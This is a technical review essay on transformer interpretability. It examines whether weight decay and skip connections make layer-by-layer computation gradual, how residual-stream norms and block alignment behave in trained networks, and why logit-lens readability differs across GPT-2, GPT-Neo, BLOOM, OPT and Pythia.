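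Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, tested the same prediction with tighter control. They generated short stories about families and asked models how two people were related, which required combining 2 to 10 stated relationships. The answer was always a single token, so they could follow it through the layers with the logit lens. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, it rose several layers earlier for easy stories. This limited evidence goes against the earlier null result, which came from averaging over many tokens and using a looser measure of difficulty.

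Their readings also show that later estimates aren't always better. In all the models, words for family relations became highly probable from about two-thirds of the way through the network. In almost all of them, that probability then dipped in the final layers, and the distribution spread out again. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the most extreme case, the lens at intermediate layers gave the right answer for up to half of the hardest questions, but the model's final output was right only 10% of the time. Its top token at the end was often a fill-in-the-blank line, perhaps because the prompts didn't follow the format the model was trained on.

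When Curth and colleagues further trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, the relation words became decodable at much earlier layers, especially in the larger models, and harder stories now took more layers than easy ones. These models lost their general language ability. When the researchers adjusted only the attention weights, by a restricted method, the models kept that ability, and their answers became decodable at about the same depth as before. The skip connections were the same in both cases, so the depth at which a model's states start to resemble its output depends on what it was trained to do as well as on its architecture.

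## Whether weight decay spreads computation over many layers

Skip connections let a network compute in small steps but don't force it to. According to *interpreting GPT*, weight decay encourages small steps because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is lower when the same total weight is spread over many layers. If a computation needs a total weight of 10, one layer with a weight of 10 has a squared weight of 100, while ten layers with a weight of 1 each have squared weights that sum to 10.

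The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a layer's effect is proportional to the size of its weights. This is true of some residual blocks, but not of the blocks in a transformer.

### Splitting a rotation

In the earlier example of rotating a two-dimensional state by 90 degrees, a single residual layer that computes h + Wh incurs a penalty of 4. If n layers share the rotation equally, each turns the state by 90/n degrees, and the total penalty is 4n(1 − cos(90°/n)). The total falls to 2.34 for two layers and 0.49 for ten, as expected from the 2020 argument.

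The MLP in a GPT-2 block, however, has two matrices, A to read the stream and B to write to it. If we ignore the nonlinearity between them, the block computes h + BAh. The product BA has to equal the old W, but weight decay now penalizes the entries of A and B. The penalty is smallest when A and B share the scaling equally. For the 90-degree rotation, each matrix can enlarge the state by a factor of 1.19, with B also turning it by 135 degrees. The squared entries of the two matrices then sum to 5.66. For a rotation by an angle θ, the smallest penalty for one block is 8 sin(θ/2).

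| Number of blocks | Total penalty, one matrix per block | Total penalty, two matrices per block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.66 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 6.12 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 0.10 | 6.28 |

When each block has two matrices, splitting the turn evenly across blocks doesn't reduce the total penalty. To halve the output of a one-matrix block, we halve its weights, which cuts the penalty to a quarter, so two half-steps together have half the penalty of one full step. With two matrices, we can halve the output by multiplying each matrix by 0.71. This only halves the penalty, so two half-steps have the same total penalty as one full step. Splitting the turn even raises the total slightly, because many small turns follow the arc of a circle, which is longer than the straight path a single block takes. A ten-block network would therefore have a lower penalty if one block made the whole turn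 and the other nine had zero weights.

This changes an earlier conclusion about basis drift. Weight decay still favours keeping the basis fixed, but spreading a rotation over many layers greatly reduces its penalty only in blocks with one matrix.

### The general rule

The same reasoning works for other kinds of block. Suppose that multiplying all of a block's weights by c multiplies its output by cᵏ. A one-matrix block has k = 1 and a two-matrix block has k = 2. To write a vector of length a, the weights must then grow in proportion to a^(1/k), and the squared weights in proportion to a^(2/k). If n blocks each write a vector of length a/n, the total penalty is proportional to

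n · (a/n)^(2/k) = a^(2/k) · n^(1 − 2/k)

For k = 1, the penalty for ten blocks is a tenth of the penalty for one. For k = 2, the number of blocks doesn't change the penalty. For k = 3, the penalty for ten blocks is 2.15 times the penalty for one, so weight decay favours doing everything in a single block.

Looking at individual neurons shows more concretely why k = 2 is neutral. Each neuron in an MLP has some weights that read from the stream and some that write to it, and the penalty is a sum over neurons. The penalty for ten neurons is therefore the same whether they are all in one block or in ten different blocks, provided they read the same thing in either case.

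The derivation also assumes that every block's input has the same length, that the small steps point in the same direction, and that training reaches the smallest penalty. GELU, the nonlinearity in GPT-2, follows the scaling rule only approximately.

Even so, k = 2 is a fair description of GPT-2's MLPs. Many recent models, including the Llama family, use gated MLPs, which have k = 3 because they multiply the outputs of two reading matrices before a third matrix writes the result. With a fixed attention pattern, an attention head has k = 2 because it writes through two matrices, value and output. It uses two more, query and key, to determine which earlier positions it attends to. If these are close to zero, the head attends to all earlier positions equally, so spreading one precise lookup over ten layers would require ten sets of large query and key weights. This again favours concentration.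 None of the main parts of a transformer has the one-matrix form that the 2020 argument depends on.

### Published versions of the argument

The exponent 2/k appears in the theory of networks without nonlinearities. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) gives the weight decay penalty for a network that multiplies L matrices together. The penalty depends on the singular values of the product, each raised to the power 2/L. These values are the factors by which the product stretches space along its main directions. A residual block with k matrices contains such a product, so the same formula applies to what the block adds, with k in place of L.

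Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, calculates the smallest penalty for whole residual networks of this linear kind. In the one-matrix case, he has to multiply the blocks' penalty by the number of blocks to keep it from vanishing as the network gets deeper, but he doesn't need this factor in the two-matrix case.

His formulas also show where the neutral result fails. Suppose a network has to enlarge a single number from 1 to 4. One two-matrix block must add 3, for a penalty of 6. Two blocks can each double the number, so the product of each block's weights is only 1 and the total penalty is 4. Splitting helps here because the second block starts from a larger input. As the number of blocks grows, the total penalty approaches 2.77. Pre-norm removes this advantage because it gives every block an input of the same length. The growth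 then doesn't compound, and adding 3 incurs a penalty of 6 regardless of the number of blocks.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, find the same division for nonlinear networks, including pre-norm transformers. They prove that residual networks with one matrix per block can fit their training data with a total penalty on the blocks that shrinks in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of blocks. With two matrices per block, the penalty in their construction stays roughly constant, so their main theorem holds only if weight decay is made weaker as L grows.

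The effect of constant weight decay on a block with little to contribute depends on how many matrices the block has. Suppose a small contribution of length s lowers the loss by gs. In a one-matrix block, the penalty grows as s², which is smaller than gs when s is small enough, so every block with something useful to add will add at least a little. In a two-matrix block, the penalty grows in proportion to s, so the block will contribute nothing unless g is above a fixed threshold. Constant weight decay could therefore leave a network of two-matrix blocks with a few working blocks and many idle ones.

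Their experiments support this indirectly. *Neural collapse* is the tendency of a classifier's final states to gather at nearly the same point for all examples of a class. If extra blocks lower the weight decay penalty for moving the states, collapse should be more complete in deeper networks. Súkeník and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Collapse became more complete with depth in one-matrix networks but hardly changed in two-matrix networks with constant decay.

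Small weights also don't guarantee that each input's state changes gradually, because a network can have tiny weights everywhere and still change any particular state in only a few layers. To prove their theorem, the researchers construct a network that processes one training example at a time, so each example's state changes only in its own group of blocks and stays the same through most of the layers. They expect better solutions to process many examples at once.

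### Transport energy

A more geometric version of the claim treats the states at each layer as a cloud of points that the network moves from a starting position to a final one. For a network of n blocks, the *transport energy* is n times the sum of a point's squared step lengths, averaged over all points. If a point travels a distance of 1 through ten blocks, ten equal steps in a straight line have an energy of 10 · 10 · 0.1² = 1. If one block makes the whole move, the energy is 10. For given starting and final clouds, the energy is lowest when every point moves in a straight line in equal steps and the matching of starting points to end points minimizes the total squared distance.

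Gai and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space*, derive a link between this energy and weight decay. The *geodesic* in their title is the path of least energy. Write ‖A‖² for the sum of A's squared entries. A residual block with matrices A and B and ReLU nonlinearities can't move a state h by more than ‖B‖ · ‖A‖ · ‖h‖. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so

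step length ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) · ‖h‖

If the weights and states stay within fixed limits during training, the energy of the whole network is at most a constant times the total squared weight, so shrinking the weights lowers this upper bound.

In a plain network, the bound for each layer is proportional to 1 + ‖W‖², and weight decay can't reduce the extra 1. A plain layer replaces h with σ(Wh), so it moves the state by σ(Wh) − h. If W = 0, the layer erases the state, which is a step of length ‖h‖.

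The theorem does not show that weight decay produces equal steps. In the example above, with two-matrix blocks and inputs of length 1, the smallest possible penalty is 2 for both the single large step and the ten small ones, so weight decay favors neither, although their energies are 10 and 1 respectively. The bound holds for both paths, but only the uneven one comes close to it.

Gai and Zhang tested the idea with two measurements. The *line-shape score* rescales every step to length 1, then divides the number of steps by the distance from start to finish. A straight path scores 1. Ten steps at right angles score √10 (about 3.16), and higher scores mean that steps partly cancel out. Because of the rescaling, the score measures changes of direction but not differences in step length. The *transport score* is the fraction of inputs for which the network pairs the starting point with the same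 end point as the pairing that minimizes total squared distance.

On MNIST, a residual network with five blocks and a weight decay of 0.0005 scored 1.12 for line shape and 0.96 for transport, both close to ideal. The researchers note that images of the same digit are very similar, which makes straight paths easier to learn.

Results for photographs are less clear. The table shows ten-block residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. The last two columns are based on each block's share of the total path length.

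| Weight decay | Test accuracy | Line-shape score | Transport score | Share of first five blocks | Largest share of one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4% | 3.47 | 0.21 | 65% | 26% |
| 0.001 | 44.1% | 3.73 | 0.82 | 61% | 25% |
| 0.005 | 55.3% | 2.26 | 0.09 | 36% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 59.7% | 2.01 | 0.006 | 6% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 44.5% | 2.45 | 0.005 | 1% | 72% |

Stronger weight decay made the paths straighter, up to a point, but the transport score fell sharply. A network that approached the path of least energy should have improved on both measures. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, where raising the decay from 0 to 0.01 improved the line-shape score from 3.79 to 2.25 but lowered the transport score from 0.68 to 0.01.

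The step lengths are the most direct evidence on spreading. Moderate decay did make them more even, since without it the first block alone covered about a quarter of the path. With more decay, the movement piled up in the late blocks, until the last one covered 72% of the distance. Some of this could be an effect of measuring absolute lengths. If every block enlarged the state by the same factor, later steps would be longer even though each block did a similar amount of work. That can't account for a last step 13 times as long as the one before it. (At a decay of 0.5 the steps were nearly equal again, but the researchers found that decay above 0.1 hinders the network from fitting its data.)

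The skip connections seem to matter more for straightness than the weight decay. Gai and Zhang also trained larger networks that process the image at four resolutions, with five blocks at each. On CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the residual version had an average line-shape score of 1.40 and a perfect transport score, while the plain version scored 4.66 and 0.006. A decay of 0.001 improved the residual network's line-shape score to 1.18, but a decay of 0.01 worsened it to 1.87.

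In *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks*, Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2020) also found that residual networks move their states relatively little, and that those with less movement tend to be more accurate on new images. They attribute the limited movement mainly to small initial weights, which produce small steps that gradient descent then changes little. This explanation doesn't involve weight decay. In a demonstration with two concentric rings of points, a nine-block network with ordinary initial weights separated the rings perfectly. With much larger initial weights, the points moved chaotically and average accuracy fell to 98%.

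Karkar and colleagues then added the sum of squared step lengths to the training loss. This restored the badly initialized network's accuracy to 99.7%. The penalty also helped on real images, most of all when data were scarce. With 100 training digits from MNIST, it raised average accuracy from 56% to 70%. The 2020 argument does apply to this penalty, because ten steps of 0.1 incur a tenth of the penalty of one step of 1, however many matrices a block has. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the weights, and how they relate to step lengths depends on k.

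None of these experiments decoded a middle layer, so they don't show whether straighter or more even paths are more readable. If a language model followed the ideal path, a straight line with equal steps, its state halfway through would be the average of the first and last states. Apart from the effect of normalization, the logit-lens scores there would be the average of the scores for the input token and for the final prediction. This is the gradual changeover that nostalgebraist expected but didn't find in GPT-2.

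### Fast ends and a slow middle

The network with the smallest weights doesn't always divide its computation evenly among layers. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (Jacot and Kaiser, 2024) studies *leaky* residual networks, whose skip connections carry forward only part of the state. Each block has to use some of its weights to replace the lost part, and this takes more weights when the state occupies more dimensions.

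Minimizing the total penalty then requires a compromise between moving slowly and directly from input to output, which keeps each change small, and staying in a low-dimensional state, which reduces the penalty for maintaining the state against the leak. As the leak gets stronger, maintenance matters more, and the best path has three phases: a fast jump from the input to a low-dimensional state, slow change through most of the layers, and a fast jump to the output. Jacot and Kaiser trained 50-layer leaky networks on an artificial task that maps 20 input numbers to 20 output numbers and can be done through a 5-dimensional summary. The trained networks used about five dimensions in the middle layers and changed rapidly near the ends. The steps are uneven even though each block in this analysis has a single matrix, a case where weight decay otherwise favours equal steps.

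A quick departure from the input followed by slow change seems to match GPT-2, but only partly. GPT-2's skip connections don't leak, and in such networks, preserving a representation from layer to layer adds nothing to the weight penalty. Jacot and Kaiser show that an ordinary residual network with very large outputs is mathematically equivalent to a leaky one with smaller outputs. The usual training loss for classifiers and language models keeps increasing the outputs, but Jacot and Kaiser describe this growth as slow and say that the three phases are harder to observe without a leak. Their theory also predicts a second jump at the end, while the lens readings of GPT-2 mostly approached the final prediction smoothly.

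Pre-norm might also create a leak, because blocks read the stream after normalization. As the stream's norm grows, anything written early makes up a smaller share of what later blocks read, unless some block writes it again. Whether this effect is strong enough to produce the jump in GPT-2 is an open question.

### Weight decay in language-model training

The argument so far assumes that, of all the weights that can perform the task, training finds those with the smallest sum of squares. Language models depart from this assumption because of their optimizer and their use of normalization.

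Most of them use AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the training loss includes a squared penalty on the weights, the penalty's gradient is divided the same way, so weights with large gradients shrink less than others. AdamW shrinks the weights separately, so every weight loses the same fraction of its value at each step.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, analyse a simplified version that keeps only the sign of each gradient:

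w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · sign(gradient)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, and λ is the strength of the decay. Two extreme cases show how this rule limits the size of a weight. If the gradient always pushes a weight in the same direction, the weight grows until the shrinkage, ηλw, equals the push, η. This happens at w = 1/λ, which is 10 for a typical λ of 0.1. If the sign of the gradient is random, the average squared weight settles near η/(2λ). With the same λ and a learning rate of 0.0006, a typical weight is about 0.05.

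Neither limit depends on how useful the weight is. Under a squared penalty, a large weight is worth keeping only if it lowers the loss enough, and the 2020 argument relies on this tradeoff. In the random case, all the blocks would end up with weights of similar size, regardless of how much computation each one does. This could make the layers more even for a different reason, though blocks with similar weights can still write vectors of very different lengths.

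Normalization also allows a pre-norm transformer's weights to shrink without changing its predictions. Suppose we halve the embedding and everything the blocks write to the stream. The stream is then half as long, but each block's normalized input is unchanged, and the final normalization restores the output. (In GPT-2, where the embedding also serves as the unembedding, the last normalization's learned scale and offset would have to double.) The penalty on the halved matrices falls by three quarters. This rescaling works equally well whether the network does its work in one large step or many small ones, so a small sum of squared weights is weak evidence about how the network divides its work.

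If weight decay doesn't penalize large computations, its effect needs another explanation. D'Angelo and colleagues propose that it works through the *effective learning rate*, which is the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights. An update of a given size changes the direction of the weights more when they are small, so by keeping them small, decay lets the network keep learning faster late in training.

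To test this, they trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, using decay strengths of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The runs with decay reached a slightly lower training loss, mostly near the end. Even the model without decay did about as well on new text as on its training text, so reduced overfitting doesn't explain the improvement. They then trained a model without decay, but adjusted its learning rate at every step to match the effective learning rate of a run with decay. Its loss followed the same course as that run's throughout. An ordinary squared penalty improved the loss similarly, so the separate shrinkage in AdamW wasn't essential. Decay also kept training at a higher learning rate from breaking down in the low-precision arithmetic that large models use.

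Whether weight decay improves the loss depends on the training set-up. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary language models of a billion weights, trained with and without decay. When the models saw 96 billion different tokens once each, decay didn't help, and the model without it learned faster. When they saw one billion tokens 96 times, removing decay made performance on new text much worse. Decay seems to limit overfitting in the second case, which is its traditional role, but most large language models train in conditions closer to the first.

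These matched runs are close to the experiment needed to test the 2020 explanation, but the researchers compared them by loss and benchmark scores, not by how well a lens decodes their middle layers. No other study discussed so far makes that comparison for language models. Comparing one run with decay and one without wouldn't be enough, because their effective learning rates would differ as well. The experiment would also need D'Angelo and colleagues' third kind of run, with no decay but a matched learning rate. If its middle layers were as readable as those of the model with decay, the difference in readability between the first two runs would come from their effective learning rates, not from the penalty on the sum of squares.

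## How smooth trained networks are from layer to layer, and what makes them so

Whatever weight decay contributes, trained networks might still change their states gradually. Researchers have measured this in at least four ways:

- *Relative step size* is the length of what a block adds, divided by the length of the state before the addition: ‖Fₗ(hₗ)‖ / ‖hₗ‖.
- *Straightness* is Gai and Zhang's line-shape score, which is 1 for a straight path and higher for a wandering one.
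- *Linear fit* is how well a single matrix predicts the states at one layer from those at the layer before.
- *Closeness to a differential equation* is how nearly the layers of a very deep network resemble snapshots of one continuous motion.

A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Growing streams and shrinking steps

In a pre-norm transformer, the length of the residual stream doesn't affect how much a block adds to it, and nothing shrinks the sum afterwards. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and every block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. By Pythagoras, the stream has length √(l + 1) after l blocks. The first block adds a vector as long as the stream itself, which turns the stream by 45 degrees. Before the 48th block, the stream has length 6.9, so the vector that block adds is only 14% as long as the stream and turns it by 8 degrees.

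Untrained models start out much like this because normalization gives all their blocks the same expected output length, as Csordás and colleagues point out. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) checks the effect in a 32-layer toy model by replacing each block's output with random noise. The size of the noise almost entirely determined how fast the stream grew. Without normalization, a block's output would scale with its input. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) shows that in that case the variance of the state grows exponentially with depth in an untrained network with residual connections and shrinks exponentially towards zero in one without them.

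Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, studied more than 30 language models. In most of them, the length of the stream grew roughly exponentially with depth after training but not before. In the largest GPT-2, it grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network. Equal additions can't produce this, because the stream's relative growth would slow with depth. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a block must write a vector 30% as long as the stream if it writes at right angles to it, or 4.5% as long if it writes in the same direction. Later blocks therefore have to write longer vectors than earlier ones. If the angles stay the same, exponential growth keeps the relative step, the length of a block's output as a fraction of the stream's, constant. The relative step shrinks only where the blocks' outputs grow more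 slowly than the stream.

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the relative step, meaning the size of a layer's update compared with the state it is added to, is fairly steady in the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and rises in the last few layers. Larger weights in later layers could keep the steps there large, but they note that weight decay discourages such weights. They studied finished models, so they could not test the effect of decay. If they are right, decay does make late steps smaller, though not for the reason given in 2020. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), standard language models also learn normalization scale factors that vary with depth, and many training recipes exempt these factors from decay. Training can therefore use them to enlarge later steps despite weight decay.

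*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the stream's magnitude as "close to free" in the forward pass. The magnitude does affect training, because the gradient that passes back through a normalization shrinks as the stream's magnitude grows. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves an upper limit on the stream's size that grows exponentially with depth, at a rate that depends on the strength of weight decay. This limit allows exponential growth but doesn't imply it.

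*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that adding each block's output to the residual stream tends to lengthen the stream unless the outputs systematically point against it. An update 30% as long as the stream shortens it only if the cosine between the two is below −0.15, so the stream in Llama can grow even in layers whose updates point somewhat against it.

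If late steps are small, the deep layers may contribute little. Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. Their remedy, as described in *LayerRoPE*, multiplies the normalized input of each block by 1/√(l + 1), counting layers from zero. If a block's output shrinks by the same factor, the stream in the example above reaches a length of 2.3 after 48 blocks instead of 7. The last block's relative step also falls, from 14% to 6%, so any benefit to deep layers must come from how the remedy changes training. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the share of layers a model uses effectively stays about the same as models grow, and that training for long chains of reasoning doesn't raise it.

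### Aligned blocks and straight paths

Even when each block changes its input only slightly, the changes can point in different directions. To check whether they align, researchers compute the matrix of derivatives of each block's output with respect to its input, leaving out the skip connection. From this matrix they extract the input directions that affect the block most and the output directions in which it responds.

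*Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) found that in residual image classifiers, each block's leading input and output directions agree with each other and with those of other blocks. Successive blocks therefore stretch the state along the same few directions. Once this pattern sets in, the i-th block stretches the leading direction by a factor of about 1 + 1/i, so a component of length 1 grows to 2, then 3, then 4. The states are evenly spaced along a straight line, although each step is smaller relative to the current length.

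Aubry and colleagues call the corresponding pattern in language models *block coupling*. It is absent before training, strengthens during training, and is strongest between neighbouring layers. Models with more coupling also score higher on benchmarks, though this is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways. They suggest that coupling also explains the exponential growth, because blocks that all stretch one direction by the same factor would multiply the stream's length in that direction at every layer. But coupling can't be the whole explanation, because this argument treats each block as a linear map, and a pre-norm block doesn't double its output when the stream doubles in length.

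The paths in language models are much less straight than those in image classifiers. Their average line-shape score fell from 6.54 before training to 4.25 after. In a network of 43 layers, unrelated steps would score about 6.6, so the untrained models' paths were close to random walks. A score of 4.25 at that depth requires an average cosine of only 0.03 between pairs of steps, so although training straightens the path, most pairs of steps could still be nearly at right angles.

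### Nearly linear transitions

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured linear fit in GPT, Llama, OPT, BLOOM and other models. They centred the states at two neighbouring layers, scaled each set to a total size of 1, and found the matrix A that best maps the first set, X, to the second, Y. Their score is

1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices A. The scores were close to 1, with a headline value of 0.99.

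Much of this high score is due to the skip connection. Suppose a block adds a completely unpredictable vector, at right angles to the state and 10% as long. No matrix can predict the addition, but it makes up only 1% of the squared length of the new state, so the score is still 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the earlier state and tried to predict only what the block had added, the fit was significantly worse. They also found that the blocks' outputs were short compared with the stream. The high score therefore reflects small steps and is weak evidence that the blocks themselves are linear.

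During pretraining, the linear fit between full states gradually declined in all the models with available checkpoints. Aubry and colleagues found that paths become straighter over training. Both can be true, because blocks can come to change the state in more similar directions while the size of each change depends less linearly on the input.

### The differential-equation limit

A residual network resembles a standard method for solving differential equations, which follows a continuous motion by taking many short steps. If we divide each block's output by the number of blocks L, the update is

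hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (1/L) · f(hₖ, θₖ)

where θₖ stands for the weights of block k. If the weights vary smoothly with depth, then as L grows the states approach the solution of

dh/ds = f(h, θ(s))

where s runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

Short steps alone don't guarantee that a residual network behaves like a continuous one. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, give an example with L blocks, each with a single weight that alternates between 1 and −1. Each block squares its weight, divides by L and adds the result to the state, so the network moves the state by 1 in total. A continuous version has to pass through all the values between −1 and 1, whose squares average 1/3, so it moves the state by only 1/3, and adding layers doesn't reduce the difference.

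Random weights can also prevent the smooth limit. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that if blocks start with independent random weights and the network divides their outputs by √L, the states approach a stochastic differential equation, whose solution jitters at every scale. With 100 unrelated steps of length 0.1, the path is 10 long but ends a distance of 1 from its start, for a line-shape score of 10. With 10,000 steps of length 0.01, the score rises to 100, so the path is less straight even though each step is shorter.

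Training might smooth the weights from layer to layer. Neighbouring blocks receive similar gradients, so blocks that start out similar should stay similar. Sander and colleagues prove this for linear blocks, provided the initial loss is small. *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (Cohen, Cont and colleagues, 2021) examines trained nonlinear networks with up to 10,321 layers. With tanh, a smooth nonlinearity, the weights approached a smooth function of depth even without weight decay. With ReLU, the weights combined a smooth trend with noise, and removing the noise raised the loss about tenfold. Convolutional networks for photographs fitted neither description, because a few layers kept large weights however deep the network was.

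Language models show a looser regularity. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from the layers of one Qwen model to those of a deeper, independently trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which is consistent with the deeper model spreading the same computation over more, smaller steps.

### Causes that experiments isolate

Skip connections have the most direct support as a cause of smoothness. Li and Papyan trained 8-block classifiers with and without them, and the blocks' leading directions aligned only in the networks with skip connections. The comparison was limited to shallow networks because 16-block networks without skip connections failed to train. They also found that randomly skipping 30% of the blocks during training strengthened the alignment. Random skipping favours blocks whose computations are compatible, since each block must work even when its neighbours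 are missing.

In *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023) isolated the effects of initialization and the nonlinearity. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, starting with either the same random weights in every block or independent ones, and judged by eye whether the trained weights varied smoothly with depth.

| Nonlinearity | Initial weights | Smooth after training? | Test accuracy |
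|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same in every block | Yes | 59.8% |
| None | Independent | No | 59.6% |
| GELU | Same in every block | Yes | 79.9% |
| GELU | Independent | No | 85.7% |
| ReLU | Same in every block | No | 88.1% |
| ReLU | Independent | No | 88.4% |

Weights varied smoothly with depth only when the layers started from shared weights and the nonlinearity had no sharp corner. Transformers commonly use smooth nonlinearities but start from independent weights, so by this evidence their weights probably don't vary smoothly with depth. This needn't conflict with the alignment between blocks, because training can give neighbouring blocks a few strong directions in common while most of their individual weights keep their initial randomness. The scale of the initial weights also matters, as Karkar and colleagues' experiment with concentric rings showed.

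The best evidence on normalization concerns the stream's length, or norm. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* compares standard models with a design meant to make blocks insensitive to this norm, and finds norms up to 120 times larger in the standard models. The data also have an effect, since blocks aligned along more directions when Li and Papyan trained on more classes.

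The evidence on weight decay is mixed. Li and Papyan used strong decay and report that it strengthens alignment, while Gai and Zhang found that it straightened paths only up to a point. The smooth tanh networks show that weight decay isn't always necessary for smoothness. All of these networks are small, and most are image classifiers. None of the studies of language models varied decay to see how it affects smoothness.

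### Smooth but unreadable, and the reverse

A network can be extremely smooth on all four measures and still have intermediate states that the logit lens can't decode. One example is a hypothetical network in which each block only rotates the state by 2 degrees, within fixed pairs of coordinates. The relative step is 3.5%, one matrix predicts each layer's state perfectly from the previous one, and the weights are the same at every depth. Over 45 layers, the state moves along a quarter of a circle, which is 11% longer than a straight line between the same endpoints, so the line-shape score is 1.11. But the state 45 layers before the end is at right angles to the final state, so the logit lens can't decode it, although a tuned lens could.

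Real models can also be smooth but hard to read. OPT and BLOOM have nearly linear transitions between layers, yet the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model.

A network can be readable without following a gradual path from the input. GPT-2 jumps at the first block and is readable after that. In the extreme case, a network could write its answer in the first block and add nothing afterwards. Its path would be as uneven as possible, but the answer could be decoded perfectly from every later layer.

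The size of each block's step affects the logit lens only through the total that the remaining blocks add. In the earlier example with equal additions at right angles, the state after 24 of 48 blocks has a cosine of 0.71 with the final state, and the state after 40 blocks has a cosine of 0.91. Small steps guarantee a good reading only near the end, where few remain. In Llama 3.1 70B, the steps become small at about the depth where the lens begins to approach the final prediction. This fits the account above but doesn't show that the small steps cause the improvement.

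Razzhigaev and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They trained small language models on simple stories and added a penalty on the angle between neighbouring layers' states. In the larger model, which had 650 million weights, the penalty made simple classifiers fitted to the intermediate states better at choosing the right ending for a story, and raised the average score on a set of language tasks from 43.3 to 46.1. The blocks became less linear, perhaps to compensate for the smaller changes in direction. Because the classifiers were fitted to the states, the result supports linking smoothness to fitted readability, but not to direct readability.

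## Why models with the same skip connections differ in readability

GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, OPT and Pythia are families of open language models in which each block adds its output to the residual stream. Nothing else alters the skip path, except in OPT 350M, which is a post-norm model. The logit lens works noticeably better on some of these models than on others, so skip connections alone are not enough for direct readability. Comparing the models therefore provides a natural experiment on the 2020 explanation.

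The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, part of an open replication of GPT-3, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21. They were using a more generous version, which nostalgebraist devised after the plain lens failed on GPT-Neo. It passes the intermediate state h through the model's last block, F, before decoding:

softmax(U · norm(h + F(h)))

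BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M fail differently, since the lens often returns the token the model has just read.

### What the models' settings rule out

In BLOOM and OPT, the lens returns the input token, which happens only if that token's column in the unembedding resembles its row in the embedding. In models with separate matrices, the two are almost unrelated. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured an average cosine between them of 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia 2.8B. BLOOM and OPT therefore very probably use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, a practice called *weight tying*.

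| Model | Embedding and unembedding | Normalization | Plain lens before the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Tied | Pre-norm | Plausible next tokens |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Tied | Pre-norm | Nothing interpretable before layer 21 |
| BLOOM 560M | Probably tied | Pre-norm | Often the input token |
| OPT 125M | Probably tied | Pre-norm | Often the input token |
| Pythia | Separate | Pre-norm | Less accurate than the tuned lens at every depth |

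Normalization can't explain the differences, because it is the same in every row. Weight tying can't explain them either, because GPT-2 and GPT-Neo both use it and only GPT-2 is readable.

Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices helps explain why the lens can return the input token. Suppose that all token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. The input token is "chord", and the blocks have so far added 0.6 times the vector for "into". With a tied matrix, "chord" scores 1 and "into" scores 0.6, so the lens returns "chord" even though the better answer is already in the stream. With separate matrices, the embedding of "chord" hardly affects any score, so the lens returns "into". A tied model therefore gives output-like readings only once its blocks have cancelled or outweighed the input's embedding, which GPT-2 does in its first block.

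Lopardo and colleagues made a closer comparison between the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. They fitted a tuned lens to each and measured how far the lens's predictions were from the model's output. At the input layer, the divergence was 9.2 bits for the tied version and 7.0 for the untied one, and the gap narrowed with depth. GPT-Neo 2.7B, which is tied, showed a similar disadvantage in its early layers compared with Pythia 2.8B, which is untied but has the same training data and codebase.

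They attribute the gap to training. In the first thousand steps, about 70% of the gradient reaching the tied matrix comes from its use as the unembedding, so the matrix becomes better suited to producing outputs than to representing inputs. Multiplying the gradient from its use as the input embedding by five made the tied matrix slightly more like an untied embedding (the cosine rose from 0.216 to 0.222) and less like an untied unembedding. Each setting had only one training run, and the two OLMo versions were trained on different editions of their dataset. Tying may contribute to GPT-Neo's poor readings, but something else must distinguish it from GPT-2.

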